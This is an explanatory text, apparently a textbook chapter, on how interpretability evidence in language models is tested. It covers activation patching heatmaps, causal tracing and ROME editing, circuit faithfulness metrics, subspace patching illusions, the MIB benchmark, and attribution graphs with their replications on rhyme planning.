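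The colours in a plot draw attention to the one property the author chose to label. True statements about cities pair names that often appear together in text, such as Tokyo and Japan, so colouring the points by how often each pair occurs might produce almost the same picture as colouring them by truth. To tell whether the plot reflects truth or frequency, the researcher would need true statements about rare pairs and false statements about common ones, such as "The city of Sydney is in New Zealand".

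## Patching heatmaps and the scores used to check them

Activation patching answered several questions about the month circle that plots had not. But it also produces figures, usually heatmaps, which can mislead readers as easily as projections can.

A patching heatmap compares three runs of a model. In the earlier example with two landmarks, the Louvre prompt gives the clean run and the Colosseum prompt gives the corrupted run. The patched run uses the corrupted prompt with one activation copied in from the clean run. Each cell shows the result of patching at one layer and token position.

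The colour of a cell often stands for a change in the *logit difference*, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a wrong one (here, "Paris" minus "Rome"). Researchers usually normalise it:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is (2 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6, meaning that restoring that one activation closed 60 per cent of the gap. The effects in different cells don't have to add up to 1, because the same information may pass through several cells in turn, so two cells with effects of 0.6 are not separate contributions of 60 per cent.

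### Causal tracing and where to edit a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used patching to study where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. In their method, *causal tracing*, they corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name. They then restored clean activations and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

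Their heatmaps, averaged over 1,000 facts, had two bright regions. One was in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to give its answer there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. The noise had lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the layer-15 activation at that token recovered 8.7 of those points. The effect at this token peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs and 1.6 points for attention outputs.

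Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts, and that the model retrieves them as it processes the end of the subject's name. They tested this with ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits carried over best to reworded prompts when they targeted the subject's last token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. This location seemed to match the bright region of the heatmap.

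That agreement was between averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether it held for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* If a fact's heatmap shows where the model stores it, editing a layer should work better for facts whose heatmaps are bright at that layer than for facts whose heatmaps are dim there.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they recorded the normalised tracing effect at each layer, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and taking the brightest token position. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, and scored the edit by

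(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit score was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero.

| What predicts the edit score | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| The layer edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

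These figures need careful reading because ROME almost always succeeded. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. A heatmap therefore had little variation to predict, and much of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects poor results at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, and with scores for how well an edit carried over to paraphrases and left related facts unchanged. ROME's high success rate also means that an edit can work in layers where the fact's heatmap is dark, which is a difficulty for the original reading of the heatmaps.

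They also tried changing the editing task to make it more like causal tracing. The heatmaps were most informative when the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise on the subject's name. Even then, the choice of layer predicted the edit's success much better, and adding the tracing effect explained only about another 3 per cent of the variance.

A fact's heatmap does not show which layer to edit, and the evidence supports only a narrower claim about where the fact is stored. Restoring activations at the subject's last token helps the model recover the answer, so those activations carry information about the fact. ROME also works better on average at that token than at others. But tracing measures what passes through the network on one prompt, while editing changes weights. A successful edit may override information that the model stores elsewhere.

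### How the settings change the heatmap

The clear peak in the published heatmaps also depended on the researchers' use of noise. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They compared adding noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The MLP effects had an obvious peak around layer 16 with noise, but it hardly stood out with swaps. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

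The choice of metric changed which tokens looked important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last token of the subject's name by the total for the tokens in the middle of the name:

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

By probability, the last token dominates. By logit difference, it is only slightly ahead with swapped subjects, and behind with noise.

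The height of a peak also depends on how many layers are restored at once. Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLP layers together to make their MLP heatmaps. When Zhang and Nanda restored layers one at a time, the peak was fairly weak. Restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. A bright band in such a heatmap may therefore come from layers that have a large effect only when restored together.

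Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise does more than remove information. They studied GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary sentences used in the head 2.6 dispute, where certain heads copy the correct name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name 58 per cent of their attention on average. A swap shifted the same pattern to the other name, while noise divided the heads' attention, with 26 per cent on one name and 21 per cent on the other. The noise had evidently disrupted the mechanism under study, so a heatmap made with it may partly show how the model behaves on unfamiliar input.

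Probability has a different weakness because it can't fall below zero. Some heads in GPT-2 small push the model away from the correct name, so patching them should lower that name's probability. But that probability was already only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so it had almost no room to fall. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, or below −0.027 in this case. One harmful head scored −0.022 and went undetected, although the logit difference detected it easily.

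They recommend swapping tokens and measuring the logit difference. They do not say that results obtained with noise are false. For some arithmetic tasks, swapping tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise. A heatmap that keeps its main features under both kinds of corruption and both metrics is better evidence than one tested with a single combination.

### A circuit and its score

Researchers use patching heatmaps to help choose the components of a circuit, then usually check the circuit with a numerical score. In the most studied example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads are mainly responsible for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and others copy the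 remaining name to the output.

To test the circuit, the researchers left its heads intact and replaced the output of all the other heads with an average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The average preserves what these sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next, but removes information about which name. The mean logit difference was 3.56 for the full model and 0.46 lower for the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness, its logit difference divided by the model's, was therefore 87 per cent.

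The researchers left all the MLPs in place when they tested the circuit. When they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 87 per cent is therefore the result for 26 heads working with a full set of MLPs.

Wang and colleagues realised that a circuit could score well and still leave out parts that the model uses, so they added a test of *completeness*, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the removal should hurt both about equally. This held when the researchers removed heads at random or one functional group at a time. But a search for the most damaging combination found a set of heads whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between the logit differences of the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference.

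A simpler circuit left out the backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, and the heads that work against the correct name. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's. By faithfulness alone it would be the better explanation, but removing heads at random revealed its incompleteness much more easily than the larger circuit's. Leaving out heads that lower the logit difference probably made up for leaving out useful ones.

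Wang and colleagues obtained a different kind of evidence by testing a prediction on new sentences. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should make it prefer the wrong name more often. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4 per cent, so the added length was not the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. Even so, the prediction could have been wrong, and it was tested on inputs that played no part in finding the circuit.

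### What counts as zero

A simple ratio treats a logit difference of zero as the score of a useless circuit. But a model may score above zero with the whole circuit removed, for example because the components left in place favour one of the names. An alternative is to subtract that baseline:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

*Ablating* a component means removing its contribution by replacing its activation with zeros, an average, or the activation from another prompt. Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the circuit 3.0, and the model with everything ablated 2.0. The simple ratio of the circuit's score to the full model's is 3.0/3.5, or 86 per cent, but it includes the 2.0 points that the model scores without the circuit. Subtracting this baseline from both scores gives (3.0 − 2.0)/(3.5 − 2.0), or 67 per cent. If the fully ablated model scored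 −1 instead, subtracting the baseline would raise the figure to 4.0/4.5, or 89 per cent.

Both versions can fall outside the range of 0 to 100 per cent. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a baseline-subtracted faithfulness of 3.48, or 348 per cent, for a circuit in Pythia-70m, and 0.07 for one in Gemma. A circuit scores above 100 per cent when it leaves out components that would have lowered the score. A score near 100 per cent can therefore also come from leaving out some components that raise the score and others that lower it, if their effects cancel out.

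Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices matter for Wang and colleagues' circuit. They kept the circuit the same and changed only the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Replace activations with those from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
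| Ignore the token positions at which the circuit says each head matters | Lower |
| Compute the replacement average from more sentences | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt instead of the logit differences | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent, and others below zero. The test that matched the original hypothesis most closely, which ablated connections at specific positions, had a median well over 100 per cent. Miller and colleagues point out that this result would have given the original researchers much less confidence in their circuit and might have led them to include different connections. The seven earlier papers they compared all tested circuits in different ways, so the published percentages are not directly comparable.

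The order of averaging can change the score substantially. Suppose that the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging before dividing gives 3.5/4.1, or 85 per cent. Averaging the two percentages, 75 and 500, gives 288 per cent, because the second prompt dominates when the model's logit difference is close to zero. In Miller and colleagues' data, a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of per cent. Even the middle half of the prompts could differ by up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit that matches the model on average may match it poorly on many individual prompts.

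Some of these choices have no correct answer, because they change what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had built by compiling a known program into its weights. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing its signal with the one from another input therefore changes nothing, which suggests the connection isn't part of the circuit, but replacing the signal with zeros breaks the program, which suggests it is. Three automated methods for finding circuits had seemed to fall short when earlier researchers used the second definition of the circuit, but they recovered it perfectly when Miller and colleagues used the first, which matched the methods' own ablations.

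### Changing the output by an unused route

Some experiments patch only a *subspace* of an activation, meaning one or a few directions within it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the output as expected even when the subspace doesn't represent the feature in question. The patch may work by activating a dormant pathway, which can affect the output but plays no part in the model's ordinary computation.

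A small invented example shows how. Suppose that an activation contains three numbers, r, p and q, and that the model's output is

r + 2q

On ordinary inputs, r and p are both 1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negative one, while q is always 0. The model outputs r + 2q, so it uses r and ignores p. If a researcher patches the direction halfway between p and q from a negative sentence into a positive one, p changes from 1 to 0 and q from 0 to −1, while r stays at 1. The output becomes 1 + 2(−1) = −1, the same as for a negative sentence.

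The patch looks like a complete success, but r never changed. Patching p or q alone would have done nothing, because the model ignores p, and q is 0 in both sentences. Patching the combined direction works because p carries the information and q affects the output. A method that searches for the direction with the strongest effect could easily find this one.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition, so a test based on it may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

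The reply weakens the case for treating subspace patching as generally unreliable, but Makelov and colleagues don't make that claim. They say that a researcher needs further evidence before calling a patched subspace faithful. The arithmetic in the example holds whichever definition is right, so a changed output alone can't show that a subspace is faithful. Patching p and q separately would expose the problem in the example, but in a real model a researcher first has to work out which parts to separate.

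### Different circuits with the same score

Even a perfect faithfulness score can fail to show which mechanism a model uses. Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary model with two identical circuits that run in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the correct answer. Keeping either circuit and ablating the rest of the model gives a score of 100 per cent, although the two circuits share no components. Testing more prompts would not help, because both circuits reproduce the model's behaviour on every prompt.

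Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*, meaning that no amount of data can single out one explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) cite earlier work from their group arguing that several incompatible explanations can satisfy the usual criteria equally well. Their experiments in this paper address a related problem by measuring how much a discovered circuit changes when a researcher repeats the search slightly differently.

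They compared circuits using the Jaccard index,

J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit)

which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. For three standard tasks and three small language models, they redrew the set of prompts at random 100 times, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and searched for a circuit each time. The average index was 0.56. Two circuits of 20 connections each with that index would share about 14. Circuits were more stable, at about 0.8, when the researchers generated new sets of prompts or paraphrased the old ones.

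Some of the variation arises because a connection's importance differs from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues measured effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Exact measurement is slow, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients. With one common gradient-based method, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

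The search settings could matter even more. In one case, two sets of options gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections for the same task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on 19 and 20 per cent of inputs, so by this measure they were about equally good. They shared only three connections, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086.

The instability is less informative for the indirect object task in the same model, where the circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of inputs. It isn't surprising that such poor circuits differ, and their differences are weak evidence about whether a good circuit would be stable. Méloux and colleagues also caution that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, because some of it may come from small samples or rough estimates. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit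 stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn sets of prompts.

Lin and Liu, whose audit found that many papers offer a score where they should state their assumptions, write that "validation is not identification." A faithfulness score measures what happened when a researcher intervened. A claim about the mechanism also requires that no other mechanism would have produced the same result. Lin and Liu say that, for patching, ruling out other mechanisms rests on three assumptions: the circuit includes every causal pathway, the patch doesn't activate a dormant one, and the metric captures the property of interest. The parallel circuits violate the first assumption, and the direction between p and q violates the second. Using probability as the metric violated the third, because it missed a harmful head.

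A researcher can look for an intervention for which the competing explanations imply different results, instead of looking for a higher score. In the imaginary model, disabling the first circuit should destroy the behaviour if that circuit is the whole mechanism and leave it intact if there is a parallel one. Wang and colleagues' completeness test and their test with the second name repeated both work this way, though neither can rule out an explanation that nobody has thought of.

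### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes some of the free choices for everyone. The benchmark specifies four tasks, the models to test, the replacement inputs for patching, and the formula for faithfulness, which subtracts the baseline. It also keeps part of the test data private. One part compares methods for finding circuits, and the other, methods for finding the features that represent a particular variable.

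For circuits, the benchmark scores a method instead of a single circuit. Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, and the researchers plot faithfulness against size. They then compute two quantities:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

where f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the connections. A high CPR means that the method finds components that help with the task. A low CMD means that its circuits behave like the full model, including where the full model does badly. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.4 raises the CPR but counts against the method in the CMD. Earlier papers had often used a single faithfulness score for both purposes.

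| Method | CMD, indirect object task in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | AUROC, model with a known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate, replacing with an average | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Gradient estimate, replacing from another prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Gradients averaged over several steps between two prompts | 0.03 | 0.71 |

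The last of these methods did best overall. The random circuits are a null model, and most methods clearly outperform them. The two gradient estimates differ only in the type of replacement, yet their CMD scores are 0.28 and 0.03. Mueller and colleagues had expected a gap, because the benchmark itself tests circuits by replacing activations with those from another prompt. A fixed test makes the scores comparable, but it also favours methods that share its design choices.

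The right-hand column comes from a model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check whether each method ranked the true connections above the others. The estimate that used an average had the worst CMD of the four methods in GPT-2 small but the best AUROC in this model. The comparison is suggestive at most, because it is between different models and only one has a known circuit. It fits the argument that reproducing a model's behaviour is different from finding the right connections. Exact patching did worse than chance on the known circuit, possibly because it was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples.

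In the other part of the benchmark, a researcher proposes a simple algorithm for the task and says which features in the model correspond to one of its variables. The test changes the variable in the algorithm and the features in the model, and checks whether both give the same output. On multiple-choice questions, for example, one variable is the position of the correct answer in the list. With directions found by distributed alignment search, which trains them to pass this kind of test, Gemma-2 2B's output matched the algorithm's 79 per cent of the time on average across layers. Selected neurons scored 56 per cent and selected SAE features 48 per cent. Across the tasks, SAE features did no better than neurons.

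No method found convincing evidence of the variable that "carries the one" in two-digit addition. Results were at chance level for Gemma and only slightly more encouraging for Llama-3.1 8B. The models might not use that algorithm, or the methods might have failed to find the variable, and the score can't distinguish these possibilities. Distributed alignment search's lead is also limited evidence, because Makelov and colleagues' criticism applies to that method. It finds directions that control the output, but the model may not normally use them.

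## Attribution graphs and how their readings are tested

Activation patching tests components a researcher has already chosen. An attribution graph is a hypothesis about which features mattered for one output and how they influenced each other, which the researcher can then test. Researchers make several judgements when turning the computed graph into a printed diagram, and the published scores cover only some of them.

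### From prompt to diagram

Ameisen and colleagues begin by training a *transcoder*. Unlike an SAE, it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Theirs is a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ)) and ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ D(k→ℓ) a(k), for k ≤ ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, has 30 million features. On average, about 235 of them are active on each token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent.

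The researchers then run the model on a chosen prompt and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from that run. They also add *error nodes*, which contain the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. The stand-in's output then matches the model's exactly, but only because these corrections supply whatever was missing. In a harder test without the corrections, the stand-in's top prediction matched that of an 18-layer research model half the time on prompts that the model answered correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

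Once the attention weights and normalisation factors are fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the value

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the direct routes between them. An activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 give an arrow of 0.6. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold.

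To prune the graph, a program ignores the signs of the arrows' weights and rescales them so that those entering each node sum to 1. It adds up the strength of every route from each node to the output, then keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80 per cent of the total influence. A person then reads the pruned graph, names the features and groups similar ones into *supernodes*, the named boxes in the printed diagram.

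| Step | What a program computes | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the MLPs | The features | How many features, and how sparse |
| Fix one prompt | Attention weights and error nodes | Which prompt |
| Trace influences | The value of every arrow | Which output to explain |
| Prune | Which nodes and arrows pass | The thresholds |
| Group and name | Examples and connections to inspect | Which features belong together, and what to call them |
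| Draw the diagram | Arrows between groups | Which groups to show |

Ameisen and colleagues call their pruning thresholds arbitrary. They also tried to automate the grouping of features, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. Some groups include features that don't closely match the group's name. In a graph about the sport Michael Jordan plays, for example, the "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. They include such features if one aspect of them is relevant to the prompt. This is reasonable, but a reader can't tell from the group's box in the graph that they have done so.

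### What the scores measure

Researchers usually report two scores for a graph. *Completeness* is the share of each node's input that comes from features or input tokens rather than error nodes, averaged across nodes with more weight on those that influence the output more. The *replacement score* is the share of the input tokens' influence on the output that passes entirely through features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both scores in roughly this way.

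Suppose an output gets 90 per cent of its input from one feature and 10 per cent from an error node, and the feature gets half its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.9, completeness is (0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5)/1.9, or 0.71. Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit for each step, while the replacement score counts only the input that can be traced all the way back to the token.

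For one prompt from a patent document, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

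These figures don't show that the open transcoders are better, because the models, the prompts and the number of active features all differ. Text length also matters, since both scores rose as conversations got longer in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. The scores' names can also refer to different quantities. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that the versions on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate these graphs, count only features that a user has placed in a group.

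Pruning lowers completeness further, as Ameisen and colleagues show for a prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The simplified diagrams in their paper show even less than the pruned graphs. The researchers chose not to score these diagrams because they leave out necessary but "boring" parts.

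A high score means that little of the influence comes from error nodes, but the real model may still compute its answer differently from the graph. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues disabled every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between the graph's predicted influence and the observed change was 0.72 on average.

Some of that agreement was almost guaranteed. With attention fixed, disabling a feature has to affect the features it directly feeds roughly as the graph predicts, because the prediction and the experiment use the same linear weights. The real test is whether the effect continues through a chain of features. The researchers compared how the stand-in and the model responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over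 further layers, so short chains in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

None of these scores tests whether the labels are right, since swapping the labels on two boxes would leave every score the same. Ameisen and colleagues leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense, and describe some of their own mistakes. They concluded from one feature's top examples that it responded to sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could find this mistake because they could run the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A feature labelled "harmful request" can't be checked this way, because there is no complete list of inputs to run it on.

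A feature's name can also be more general than the feature itself. Across twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", no single feature was active on all of them, so a box labelled "say 'during'" could contain different features for different prompts.

Rewording a prompt can also change which features are most active. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced words with synonyms and compared the 20 most active features before and after. For transcoders in four open models, the average overlap across layers after changing one word was equivalent to about 15 to 18 shared features out of 20. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 9 and 14. Ladner and Althoff treat these changes as attacks, so ordinary rewording may reduce the overlap less. The drop is partly due to changes in the model's output,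 since single-word changes altered its next-token prediction 21 per cent of the time.

### A rhyme planned in advance

The best-known attribution graph comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) and traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

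In the graph for "rabbit", however, features for the rhyming sound, active at the word "it", fed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Those features then fed others that promoted "rabbit" at the end of that line. A reader would conclude from this graph that the model chose a target word in advance and wrote towards it.

Lindsey and colleagues tested two parts of that conclusion. To find out whether the early features affected the final word, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, one token position at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they did this at the line break. Suppression could hardly have worked at other positions, since the suppressed features were active only at the line break, but adding the "green" feature could have.

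They also examined the words in between. In a graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features that precede comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording to suit "habit". When the researchers let the model rewrite the whole line, it often changed the sentence structure to reach the new ending. This is stronger evidence of planning than the change in the final word, because suppressing features that merely made "rabbit" more likely would not obviously rearrange the earlier words.

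Finally, they added either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the added word 70 per cent of the time. If they tried both words on each poem, this is 35 successes in 50 trials, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 57 to 83 per cent. One of the successes they print ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", so the scoring rule isn't entirely clear.

The 70 per cent figure measures how well the intervention works, not how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word. The evidence supports the claim that the model planned the rhyme in the carrot couplet, and it shows that the model plans some rhymes in general, but not how often.

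The steering also involved choices that could have favoured the expected result. The researchers often had to push features to several times their natural strength, or to negative values, before the output changed. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically tried the intervention over different ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. The results would be more convincing if they were compared with the best result from running the same search on random features.

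### How often a graph is useful

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as successes and a biased sample. They fixed the names and groups before running the interventions, so they could not adjust a label to fit the result. But they did not register their hypotheses in advance or make a blinded comparison.

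"A quarter" is a rough estimate, given without a list of prompts or a definition of satisfying insight. It still helps readers interpret a paper with ten clear graphs, which might come from about 40 attempts. The failures also follow patterns. Because the method holds attention fixed, it does badly when the important step is deciding where to attend, as with induction heads. When a text repeats "Aunt Sally", the graph traces the second "Sally" to the first but doesn't show the match between the two uses of "Aunt". On an obfuscated request for malware, almost all the nodes over the disguised words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what led the model to refuse.

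### The same analysis with open tools

Claude 3.5 Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary, so outside researchers have tested the method on smaller open models. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library many of them use. The library computes the graph for any prompt on supported models with up to 14 billion parameters, prunes it to the user's thresholds and runs interventions. The user still groups and names the features. In the paper's example, Gemma-2 2B continues a sentence that begins "The keys on the cabinet", and the graph includes a feature that appears to respond at the end of plural subjects.

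When a user changes a feature, the library by default recalculates the other features within the affected layers. Ameisen and colleagues mostly held those layers at precomputed values, because recalculating can let errors build up. The library offers both options, and the choice affects comparisons with the original work, so anyone who reports an intervention should specify which one they used.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations that includes some of the original authors, reviewed the early replications. They report that Gemma-2 2B completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas much as Claude does. Features for Texas become active first and then features that promote "Austin", alongside shortcuts that go straight from Dallas to Austin. In the original study, replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento".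 The claim that a model can recall a fact in two steps held up for this prompt, but they don't report what share of similar prompts show the pattern.

Another replication re-examined a known mechanism in GPT-2. The model is told that a war began in 1711 and has to complete the end year with a number above 11. The graph contained sensible features, such as one that responds to start years ending in a number near 11 and promotes larger numbers. It also contained a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The result differed somewhat from an earlier account, mainly because many of the features responded only to narrow ranges of years. The replication supports the claim that graphs recover relevant structure, but it limits what one graph can show about the model's general method. The review describes graphs as "execution traces" of single prompts.

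It also warns that transcoders can break up geometric structure. Studies using other methods had found that models represent numbers on a helix and add by trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs of addition show lookup tables. Both could describe the same computation, so lookup tables in a graph are weak evidence that the model lacks a more unified method.

The review also compared different transcoders, using 260 prompts for GPT-2. Cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores than single-layer ones with a similar number of parameters, as the original paper claimed, although the gap was not dramatic. The comparison also exposed a weakness in the score, which can fall even as the stand-in becomes a better imitation of the model. When the researchers trained one set of transcoders further to imitate GPT-2's predictions, the divergence from those predictions fell from 0.33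 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### Looking for the plan in other models

Planning has been re-tested most thoroughly. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes it both to produce a particular later word and to write words beforehand that fit. In their simplest task, the model predicts the next word after "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an", it has to anticipate a word such as "accountant".

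They tested Qwen-3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All did well when the answer was "a", the more common article, but only the largest reliably produced "an". To find planning features for every example, the researchers used a rule instead of judging each label by eye. A feature had to be active at the last token and either promote the planned word or have that word in at least five of its top ten examples.

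Switching these features off reduced correct uses of "an", and multiplying them by five greatly increased correct uses on examples the model had got wrong. Multiplying random features did not help. The planning features had a much weaker effect when the researchers stopped them from acting through other features, so "accountant" features probably don't just promote "an" directly. In these models, the tests supported the claim that a planned word can shape the word before it, though mainly for "an", the less common article.

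Couplets gave a different result. Given 985 first lines on 43 topics, the larger models rhymed more than half the time. Their graphs contained features for the rhyme and for the approaching end of the line, but Hanna and Ameisen found that even large models seldom planned far ahead. The claim that a planned rhyme shapes the line leading up to it did not hold for Qwen-3.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, focused on the experiment with token positions. He used seven combinations of open models, with up to 2.6 billion parameters, and cross-layer transcoders. In each combination, the intervention worked at only one position, which was never the line break. It was the last token before the rhyming word in six combinations and one token earlier in the other. The results therefore resemble a successful replication only in that a single position worked. Only two combinations raised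 the probability of the added word enough to change the text, to 0.48 and 0.85.

Random features also had their largest effect on the output at the last token, because the model is about to choose a word there. A single peak therefore proves little. The rhyme features had a much larger effect, however. In Gemma 2 2B, no random feature raised the probability of its own preferred word above 0.000004, compared with 0.48 for the rhyme feature.

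Jacopin also intervened at the line break and let the model write the whole line. In one set of 720 lines, 703 began with the added word, and the rhyme did not change. He may have chosen the wrong features, however. No tool could compute attribution graphs for these transcoders on his hardware, so he chose features by the words they promote, which favours features that act immediately. He therefore ran a final test without the transcoders, replacing the model's entire activation at the line break, at every layer, with one from a poem that needed a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

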